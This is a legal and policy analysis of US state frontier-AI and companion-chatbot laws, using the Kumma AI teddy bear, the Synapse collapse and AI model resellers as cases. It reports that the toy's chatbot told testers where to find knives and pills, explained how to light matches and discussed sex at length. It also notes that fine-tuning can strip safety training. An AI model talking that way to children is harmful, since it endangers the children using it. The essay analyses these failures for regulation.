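Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report lists basic facts such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also bar it from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers.

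A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
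|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state (large developers only) | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
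| Independent audit (large developers only) | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Since developers sell their models across the country, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. That standard is fairly undemanding. A developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk and then do what it said, but ARI points out that the state laws don't guarantee that the company's framework is adequate. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the Illinois audit as the main difference from the other two laws. The audit checks compliance with these requirements, so an auditor could pass a company that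 faithfully followed a weak framework.

California's lawmakers narrowed their bill to answer its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature also passed a bill with much larger fines at first, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

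The fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law in each state but face no fine under these laws. California does let employees of any frontier developer sue over retaliation.

### Whose compute counts when a company fine-tunes a model?

A developer might publish the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a start-up might then use another 10^21 operations to fine-tune it on pension paperwork. It isn't clear whether the start-up would then be a frontier developer.

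Under each law, a model's compute includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Counted this way, the start-up's version took 2.00001 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. It is unclear whether the start-up can be its frontier developer when another company did nearly all the training.

On the **broad reading**, fine-tuning is a kind of training, so the start-up has trained a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer uses the compute test for models, which includes the original training run. This reading therefore makes the start-up a frontier developer, even though its fine-tuning added almost nothing to the total compute.

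California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the test. On a narrow reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer, though its model may be a frontier model, because the start-up itself used only a hundred-thousandth of that compute.

The clause about what the developer "has used" seems to favour the narrow reading, since it would otherwise add little to the requirement that the company trained a frontier model. But lawmakers may have included it to cover a company that has started a large training run and not yet finished. Illinois's definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the test, and has no separate clause about what that person has used. The narrow reading is still possible there, but the text supports it less.

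The purpose of the Californian law also supports the narrow reading. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Assembly committee described a frontier developer as someone with access to enough compute to meet the threshold, which the start-up doesn't have. But courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and a committee's summary isn't law. The narrow reading is probably the better one, but a court might not adopt it.

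Legal advisers have mostly been cautious. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, tells companies to count compute cumulatively across original training and later fine-tuning. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that "substantially modify" large models to treat SB 53 as a priority. Neither settles whether a company must count compute that someone else used.

California had considered a clearer rule. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes an earlier version that set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute, similar to the EU's one third. Under either version, the pension start-up would have known that it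 was outside the rule.

Under the broad reading, the start-up would have to publish a list of basic facts and report any critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't face a fine. An insurer with $2 billion in revenue that did the same fine-tuning would be a large frontier developer. It would have to write a framework and would face million-dollar fines for not following it. In Illinois it would also need a yearly audit. The choice of reading therefore matters most to large companies that don't otherwise develop AI.

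Under the narrow reading, if a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another company adds 2 × 10^25, the resulting model is above the threshold, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The EU's guidelines seem to have a similar gap just below their systemic-risk threshold.

A company can also avoid the count by training a smaller model to imitate a frontier model's answers, which is called distillation. New York's original bill covered some distilled models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), but the amended law has no such clause.

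The original developer's duties after someone else modifies its model are also uncertain. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, asks whether the developer must publish a new transparency report, which may be impossible if the model's weights are public and the modifier is anonymous. It probably doesn't have to, because the duty applies to a frontier developer that deploys the modified version, and the original developer hasn't deployed it. The duty to report incidents is less clear, because it covers incidents involving a developer's own frontier models ("its" models), and the laws don't specify whether a version that someone else has retrained still counts as the original developer's.

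### Five companies under the three laws

The result for each of these companies is the same in all three states, apart from some differences in wording.

| Company | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper with $2 billion in revenue and no model of its own | Outside | It hasn't trained a frontier model, so its revenue doesn't matter |
| A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model already above 10^26 | Unclear | Frontier developer on the broad reading, outside on the narrow one |
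| A laboratory above the compute threshold with $100 million in revenue | Frontier developer, but not large | It meets the compute test but not the revenue test |
| An app company owned by a frontier developer | Outside, unless it trains a frontier model itself | Its owner's revenue counts as its own, but its owner's training doesn't |
| A cloud reseller | Outside | It hosts a model that another company trained |

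Wrappers and resellers are the easiest cases to classify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, license or host other companies' models, or build apps on them, are not frontier developers. A cloud company that also trains its own models could still be covered because of the models it trains.

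The laboratory would need wealthy investors, because 10^26 operations cost about $110 million at the chip price assumed earlier for the EU's limits, more than the laboratory earns in a year. If another company controlled the laboratory, that company's revenue would count too and could easily take the total above $500 million. A minority investor without control isn't an affiliate, so its revenue wouldn't count, however much it invested.

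The app company doesn't become a frontier developer just because its owner is one, since the laws mention affiliates only in the revenue test. The owner still has to assess the model and report incidents, whether they occur in the affiliated app or in an unrelated wrapper. But if the app company trained a frontier model, its owner's revenue could make it a large developer from the start. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. A regulator might argue that this covers the owner and the app company together, particularly if they trained the model jointly.

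### Which gaps did lawmakers intend?

Lawmakers clearly left small companies out deliberately. Besides its concern about companies behind the frontier, California's legislature recorded in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that more legislation might then be needed.

Supporters thought the trade-off was worthwhile. Anthropic, which backed SB 53, told the committee that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. It also said the law would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Compliance would therefore take those developers relatively little extra work, while a small company would have to start from scratch. *sb 53 faqs*, written about an earlier draft, adds that the high thresholds protect small developers of open-source models.

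The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups replied that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. They also quoted the expert group the governor set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group had warned that thresholds based on company size could miss important small developers while covering established companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The insurer in the fine-tuning example could be one of those established companies.

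The trade groups overstated their case a little by describing SB 53 as covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties under the law. DeepSeek's best-known models probably used well under 10^26 operations, so removing the revenue test probably wouldn't have covered them. The objection is stronger against the compute threshold. In his veto message on SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but requires much less of the companies above it.

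An excluded company could also do serious harm with a model above the threshold, because fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's safety training. A start-up that did this to an open-weight frontier model might make it much more likely to help with a biological weapon. The start-up would have no duties on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, it would have to publish the model's intended uses and supported languages, but not test whether the safeguards still worked, because only large developers must describe and follow a process for assessing catastrophic risk.

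The laws partly address this danger through the original developer. They define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so if a large developer publishes its weights, its risk assessment should cover what others may do with them. This safeguard is less useful if the original developer is too small to need a framework or has no connection with these states.

Some of the other gaps look accidental:

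- **Laboratories with investors but no sales.** A company could raise billions of dollars and train a model far above the threshold before it had earned anything. It would have only the lighter duties, although California's legislature describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced". ARI's proposed test, which is based on spending at least $100 million a year on training, would cover it.
- **Incidents that the developer can't see.** If a wrapper's maker discovers that its product has carried out a catastrophic cyberattack, none of the three laws requires it to tell anyone. It may report the incident as a member of the public. The developer must report it, but only once it finds out, and a developer whose model runs on Amazon's Bedrock doesn't see the conversations.
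- **An undefined term.** New York and Illinois set a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without having registered. Neither law defines that term. Read alone, the clause could cover a cloud reseller or a wrapper, but the duty to register applies only to large frontier developers, so this is probably a drafting mistake.

The lack of a fine for smaller frontier developers is harder to classify. Lawmakers clearly wanted to treat these companies more gently, which may be why they set no fine. But the incident reports are meant to warn the state about events that could kill dozens of people, so it seems odd to require them without penalizing companies that withhold them.

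### Enforcement and guidance so far

California's attorney general, who alone can seek fines under SB 53, doesn't appear to have brought a public case. None of the three states seems to have published guidance on how to count compute for a fine-tuned model. The New York and Illinois laws aren't yet in force, though New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

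Registration should help officials find the companies they are meant to supervise. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that California has no registration system. New York and Illinois require only large developers to register, so a smaller frontier developer could go unnoticed there. Kwon and Casper also found that neither California nor New York defines which changes to a model require updated disclosures. Large developers have to set their own criteria in their frameworks, but smaller ones have no framework.

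New York may be able to resolve some of these questions fastest, because the office that will run the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers removed that power. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. A start-up that wants to fine-tune an open-weight model may not know whether the original was above the threshold. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the state laws have no fallback figure for such cases.

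## A talking toy and California's law on companion chatbots

In November 2025 a consumer group reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear, would explain sexual fetishes to whoever was talking to it. The bear ran on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI soon cut off the maker's access. None of the three state laws for frontier developers covers such a toymaker, because it trains no model and poses no catastrophic risk. But shortly before the report, California had passed SB 243, which puts duties on anyone who offers the public a companion chatbot, whoever trained the model.

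### What the testers found

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund's annual toy-safety report. One couldn't stay connected to the internet, so they fully tested only three. Kumma, a $99 plush bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another company's model on a web page.

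When it ran on GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where in a house to find knives, pills and matches, though it sometimes added that they should ask an adult. In short conversations it tended to give a little information about sex or drugs and then change the subject. In longer ones, lasting up to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the testers hadn't mentioned. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

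The testers were adults looking for failures, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also answered differently from one attempt to the next, so the tests can't show how often a child would hear any of this.

It is hard to say how much of the fault was FoloToy's. Another of the toys, Curio's plush rocket, refused to answer most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio doesn't disclose which model the rocket uses, but its privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If the rocket does use an OpenAI model, Curio's own safeguards probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI's model may also have contributed to the problems with FoloToy's toy, since OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

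### OpenAI's contract terms as a private perimeter

OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it rents its models to companies that make toys for them. Its usage policies require those companies to keep minors safe and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. According to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that these rules apply to every developer who uses its API and that it monitors and enforces them.

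Such terms work like a private regulatory perimeter. The upstream developer decides what its customers may do with the model, looks for breaches and can cut a customer off. It can act much faster than a legislature. PIRG published its report on 13 November, and a week later OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) described the suspension. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and promised a safety audit of all its products.

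FoloToy put the toys back on sale before the end of the month. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes the company as saying this followed "a full week of rigorous review". Reports differ on which model the bear now used. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's web page offered two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, though neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. AFP reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports may be right, because the bear had offered a choice of models before. FoloToy either regained access to OpenAI's models within two weeks or found another supplier in about the same time.

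*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that when PIRG tested the bear Kumma again in December, it no longer discussed matches or kink. The suspension, the bad publicity, or a newer model may have caused the change. But PIRG also tested a toy rabbit from another company, Alilo, which advertised it as running on GPT-4o mini, and the rabbit did discuss kink.

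Developers often learn of such products late. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had reported the bear, so its own monitoring had either missed the conversations or not led to a suspension. In March 2026 PIRG described signing up for access to several companies' models. According to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, Google, OpenAI and xAI did not substantively vet whether PIRG's product was for children. Anthropic did ask, but PIRG could still build a teddy-bear chatbot on its platform, as it could on Google's and OpenAI's. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that building the test bots took less than 15 minutes. A developer that doesn't ask at sign-up has to work out from the conversations that a child is talking, and it may not see those conversations if the toymaker rents the model through Amazon's Bedrock.

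Developers also earn money from the companies they police. OpenAI announced a partnership with the toymaker Mattel in 2025, so it has a commercial interest in the market for AI toys. That doesn't show that OpenAI was lenient with FoloToy. Bad publicity gives it a reason to be strict, but mainly in cases that become public.

A developer has power only over its own model. OpenAI couldn't have prevented the instructions for lighting a match, because they came from Mistral's model. If FoloToy had run a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers, the developer would have had no account to suspend. The model's licence might forbid such a use, but the developer would have to discover the breach and probably go to court.

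### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It defines an operator as anyone who offers people in California a platform for talking to companion chatbots. The definition does not depend on revenue, compute or who trained the model. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads it as covering any business that deploys such a chatbot, even if someone else built the chatbot.

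A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. SB 243 excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, internal business work, research or technical help
- characters in video games that can talk only about the game, and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
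- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response

The first exclusion would probably exempt the pension assistant from the law, as long as its users couldn't also treat it as a friend.

An operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must warn them that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It can't offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

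If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. This gives families a more specific claim than general liability law, which families suing the companion-app company Character.AI had to rely on. A usage policy gives families no such claim, because the toymaker's obligations under it are to OpenAI.

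### A bear, a companion app and a general assistant

Kumma is probably a companion chatbot, and FoloToy would be its operator if it sold the bear to Californians. OpenAI probably wouldn't be an operator, because it supplies FoloToy, not the child. SB 243 would have done little about what the testers found. Its rules on harmful content concern suicide, self-harm and sex, so they don't cover telling a child where to find matches. The sexual conversations involved no images, and it is doubtful whether describing a sexual practice, or asking which one sounds fun, counts as directly telling a child to do it. FoloToy could also argue that it didn't know its users were minors, since it stated no age range and the bear had no age setting, but a court might not accept that argument because the product is a teddy bear.

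**The companion app.** A two-person start-up that rents a model and sells a virtual friend is clearly an operator under SB 243. It has the same duties as a company with a billion users, even though the frontier laws don't cover it and the EU's one-third rule wouldn't either. It can carry out most of these duties because it usually sees the conversations and controls the app. It may need the model developer's help to detect suicidal users reliably, and Bass, Berry & Sims advise operators to consider changing their contracts with suppliers. A rule for deployers can therefore create some duties for developers, but only if the start-up has enough bargaining power to get them into the contract.

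**The general assistant.** OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a companion, but the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and many people confide in general assistants. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether the law covers general-purpose products. A later Californian law suggests that legislators think it does. SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", uses SB 243's definition and is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It also exempts chatbots that employers offer only to their staff, which would make little sense if the definition covered only virtual friends. If this reading is right, OpenAI is an operator when it runs ChatGPT, but not when it rents a model to the start-up.

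### The two laws of September 2026

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 and SB 867, a temporary ban on AI toys, on 10 September 2026. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) lists plush toys that told children how to light matches among the stories behind that day's bills. The final texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and *SB 867* (2026).

| | SB 243 | SB 1119 | SB 867 |
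|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform in California | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot there, with some exceptions for workplaces and universities | Anyone who makes or sells a toy that includes one |
| Main requirement | Suicide protocol and disclosures | Age checks, risk assessments and limits on children's use | No such toys until 2031 |
| Size test | None | Only for audits: operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 | None |
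| Who can sue | Anyone a violation injures | Public prosecutors, and children harmed by certain violations | Anyone a violation injures |

SB 1119 addresses several of SB 243's weaknesses. An operator must either determine a user's age or give everyone most of the protections meant for children, so it can no longer avoid the rules by not knowing the user's age. Before launching a new chatbot that children can use, it must assess foreseeable physical harm as well as severe psychological harm. That assessment should cover a toy telling a child where to find matches. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported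 the bill.

The audit rule adds an entity-based test, the operator's size, to a law that otherwise regulates by activity. Every operator that admits children must protect them, but until 2032 only the largest must pay an independent auditor to check that they do. This spares start-ups an expense, though a small company with no safety staff may most need an audit.

SB 1119 may also have created an accidental gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, which under California's normal timetable for new laws would happen on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. Unless another law covers those six months, operators will have fewer duties towards children than they have now, although the suicide protocol will still apply.

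The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* reports that a growing number of states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, and that New York was considering proposals that could affect AI toys. In March, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to use its full authority against companies that deceive or mistreat buyers of AI toys.

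### Designing around the definition

An activity-based rule has to define the activity it covers, and SB 867's definition changed several times during drafting. The first version, the California Legislature's *Toys* (2025), covered products that manufacturers designed or intended for children 12 or under. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* describes a later version that covered toys for anyone under 18. The final law covers physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Including marketing makes it harder for a company like FoloToy to avoid the law by leaving the age range off the box.

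A company could also try to avoid the ban by selling its bear as a desk ornament for adults. It could put the same chatbot behind a cartoon bear in a phone app, which isn't a physical product and so comes under SB 1119 instead of the ban. Kumma's microphone and speaker are in a separate box that zips inside the bear, so a company might try selling the box and the bear separately. Courts may reject some of these workarounds, but a parent could easily end up with much the same product.

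A company could also avoid the rule by making its chatbot less of a companion. Murray and colleagues found that the third toy, a robot called Miko 3, usually forgot what testers had just told it, so its maker might argue that it can't sustain a relationship. But the robot also told a tester "I love being your companion", and sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. The definition doesn't make clear whether a chatbot that expresses affection but has no memory counts. If companies avoid the rule by removing both, the avoidance does no harm, because the change serves the rule's purpose.

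The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the law bans a toy however good its safeguards are. The tests partly support this objection, since the toys differed a good deal and Kumma improved within a month. They also show why legislators didn't want to rely on toymakers, since the Alilo rabbit failed a month after the Kumma scandal. Little evidence exists yet on how AI companions affect young children's development, which supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one. The broader complaint that use-based rules burden ordinary businesses is weaker here because the ban is so narrow.

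California's ban came ten months after PIRG's report, whereas OpenAI acted within about a week. But the ban lasts until 2031, while OpenAI's suspension kept Kumma off the market only briefly and may not have been the reason FoloToy stopped sales. Enforcing the ban against FoloToy could be difficult because the company is in Singapore and sells the bear from its own website, though California can act against local shops that stock it. Hacker and colleagues argued that a country can often reach local deployers more easily than a foreign developer, but in this case the deployer is foreign and the developer is in San Francisco. OpenAI could cut off a banned toy that uses its models wherever the toymaker is based, but none of the three laws requires a developer to ask what its customers are building or to act when someone reports them.

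## Middlemen between the regulated firm and the user

OpenAI could cut off the toymaker FoloToy because FoloToy had an account with it. When a model reaches the public through a reseller, the developer may know only the reseller. Several American banks dealt with customers through a similar middleman, Synapse. When it collapsed in 2024, tens of thousands of people lost access to their money. Every bank involved was regulated, but none had a reliable record of how much belonged to each customer.

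### How Synapse kept the records

Synapse sold software that connected financial apps to banks. Apps such as Yotta had customers but weren't banks, and the banks dealt with those customers through the apps and Synapse. According to the bankruptcy trustee's June 2024 report (Cravath, 2024), most of the customers' money was in pooled accounts at four banks. Each bank could see how much was in its own pool but relied on Synapse's ledger to know whose money it was.

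The most detailed account of what went wrong is the *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, filed against Synapse in the bankruptcy court. The allegations never went to trial because Synapse agreed to a judgment.

According to the complaint, the arrangement became much more complicated in 2023. Synapse began to offer a "cash management program" that spread customers' money over several banks, and marketed it as a way to get more deposit insurance. A customer's money might then move like this:

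1. Her wages arrived at Evolve Bank & Trust, Synapse's original partner.
2. Synapse moved them to its own brokerage subsidiary.
3. The subsidiary put them in a pooled account at another bank, such as AMG National Trust.
4. When she made a bank transfer, Lineage Bank sent the payment on Synapse's instructions.
5. When she used her debit card, Evolve processed the purchase.

Synapse was responsible for tracking her money through all these steps. By September 2023, both Synapse and Evolve knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have, and each has publicly blamed the other.

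Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and hoped to sell its business. The buyer insisted that the accounts at Evolve be fully funded first, and Synapse and Evolve couldn't agree on how to do that. On 11 May Evolve lost access to the dashboard that showed customers' balances, and Synapse stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve froze all activity the same day, and Lineage froze its accounts too. Customers couldn't use their cards, pay bills or receive their wages. Some told the CFPB that they couldn't afford food or rent.

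### The shortfall and the wait

The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), as trustee. According to Banking Dive, she first found that the banks held about $180 million for customers who were owed $265 million, so roughly a third was missing. Later estimates were similar. In June 2024 at least one bank told her the gap was $65 million to $96 million, and the CFPB's complaint uses her estimate of $60 million to $90 million.

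Nobody has established where the money went. In a January 2025 report (Cravath, 2025), the trustee concluded that the shortfall appeared to predate the bankruptcy. Its exact size and source could not be determined because the records were too tangled and the bankrupt company was too short of funds. PYMNTS's *Making Sense of For Benefit Accounts (FBOs) and FinTech’s Future* reports that Synapse's former chief executive told a creditors' hearing that the company may have mixed customers' money with the apps' reserves and its own operating funds.

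An example shows why the banks didn't just pay people the amounts in the ledger. Suppose the ledger lists ten customers with $100 each at one bank, but the bank's pool contains only $700. The other $300 may have disappeared, or the ledger may be wrong and three of the customers may have their money at another bank. If the bank pays each customer in full as they ask, the last three get nothing, and if it pays everyone $70, it may underpay seven people who were owed the full amount.

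The banks had to rebuild the records before they could choose. Evolve hired a consultant, who worked from the bank's own files and the Federal Reserve's, and Lineage hired a former Synapse employee. AMG began paying customers in May 2024 and the other two in June, but some people waited more than eight months. The banks eventually paid out the "vast majority" of the $219 million they had frozen, according to PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion*. Many customers still didn't receive their full balance.

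### Why deposit insurance didn't pay

Deposit insurance pays when an insured bank fails. None of these banks had failed, so the insurance didn't protect customers from a middleman that lost track of their money. The FDIC noted, as quoted in regreport.info's *Proposal would require better recordkeeping on certain fintech deposits in insured banks* (2024), that many customers had seen advertisements describing their money as FDIC insured and may have believed it would stay safe and accessible.

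The CFPB found another way to compensate customers, through its Civil Penalty Fund, which holds fines from other cases. According to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, the September 2025 judgment included a $1 penalty because any penalty allows the agency to use the fund. In November 2025 the agency allocated $46,248,291 to Synapse's victims, which would cover between half and about three quarters of the estimated shortfall.

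In May 2026, two years after the freeze, the CFPB still hadn't begun to take claims for the money, according to the *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) from California's financial regulator, the DFPI. Yotta also sued Evolve for mismanaging customers' money, but a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because the bankrupt Synapse should have been a defendant too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Evolve Bank Dodges Yotta Suit Over Synapse-Linked Funds Misuse* (2026).

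### What the regulators did next

Regulators took action against two of the partner banks, but not specifically over Synapse's ledger. In June 2024, after examinations the year before, the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to better manage the risks of its fintech partnerships. It described the order as independent of the Synapse bankruptcy. In June 2026 Lineage agreed to an FDIC order without admitting or denying any charges. The terms listed in PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) concern its earnings, problem loans, capital and reliance on brokered deposits. PYMNTS's *Ex-Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Rebrands as Harpeth in Community Banking Pivot* (2026) reports that Lineage has since renamed itself Harpeth Bank & Trust and turned to community banking.

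The FDIC's main response was a proposed rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), which covers pooled accounts from which customers can make payments. A bank would have to reconcile these accounts every day so that the records showed what each customer owned. It would also have to have someone independent check any outside record-keeper once a year (American Banker's *FDIC proposes new custodial deposit rule, finalizes merger policy*). An executive would have to certify each year that the bank had implemented and tested the system (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

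The rule would probably have exposed the deficit at Evolve much sooner. It might have done less for the cash management program, because it exempts accounts that brokers set up under securities law. Synapse's subsidiary was a registered broker-dealer, and the pooled accounts at AMG were in its name. The FDIC exempted such accounts because other record-keeping rules already apply to them, but those rules didn't prevent the confusion at Synapse.

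The proposal seems to have stalled. All five FDIC board members voted to publish it in September 2024, but one of them, Travis Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, doubted that the agency had the legal authority to adopt it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025) noted that the agency withdrew several other proposals in March 2025 but left this one pending. The FDIC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* for the following year doesn't include it. Hill (2026) didn't mention it in *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*, his June 2026 testimony to Congress, but he did say that regulators were revising their guidance on banks' outside partners, because the existing version made banks spend too much effort on low-risk relationships.

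The FDIC has since moved further from detailed record-keeping rules. In October 2026 it proposed to scrap a requirement that banks with at least two million deposit accounts build systems to calculate how much of each customer's money is insured, according to *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks* (Gayed, 2026). A proposal on custodial deposits followed in November, but it implements part of a housing law and appears to be separate (*FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice*, EconoTimes, 2026).

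Synapse was always at least partly inside the regulatory perimeter. Consumer law treats a company in its position as a "service provider", so the CFPB could sue it. But the CFPB did not sue until 15 months after the freeze. Before the freeze, Synapse and Evolve had known about the deficit for about eight months while customers kept using their accounts. The banks' contracts with Synapse gave them access to its records, but that access failed when they most needed it.

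### Three ways to resell a model

AI resellers also stand between a company that lawmakers watch closely and users the company may never identify. They reach their customers in three different ways.

**Cloud marketplaces**, such as Amazon's Bedrock, sell access to models under contracts with the developers. The cloud company knows which business is renting a model but usually doesn't know who that business's users are, and the developer knows even less.

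**Routing services** give a customer one account and one bill for models from many developers, and may choose a model for each request. The developer's customer is typically the routing service, so the developer may be able to read a request without knowing who wrote it. If the developer finds abuse, it can ask the service to deal with the person responsible, or cut off the service, which also cuts off all the service's other customers.

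**Unauthorised resellers** sell access in breach of the developer's terms, through accounts they opened under false pretences or that belong to someone else. The developer receives the requests and can close the account, but the name on the account doesn't identify the user.

| | Cloud marketplace | Routing service | Unauthorised reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the end user? | The business that rents the model, if anyone; the cloud company knows that business | The routing service, or the business that uses it | At most the reseller |
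| Who keeps logs? | The cloud company, on its own terms | The routing service, the developer, both or neither, depending on their terms | The developer may, but under the wrong name |
| Who can cut off access? | The cloud company, for one account; the developer, by withdrawing its model | The service, for one customer; the developer, for the whole service | The developer, for one account at a time |

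These arrangements can also be stacked. A wrapper might rent from a routing service, which rents from a cloud company, which hosts the developer's model. Even if each company has accurate records of its own customer, tracing one user might take records from all four. If one of them keeps no logs or has gone out of business, the others can't supply the missing records.

Criminals already use resold access. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It linked the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier that year, in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to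 copy its models' abilities, and said commercial proxy services were reselling access to its models on a large scale.

The NCSC didn't separate attacks that used resold access from those that used open models, so its report can't show how many attacks better identity checks would prevent. An attacker who loses a resold account can also switch to an open model. Checks on resellers would therefore be most useful where the models they resell are much more capable than open models.

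### Model access is not a deposit

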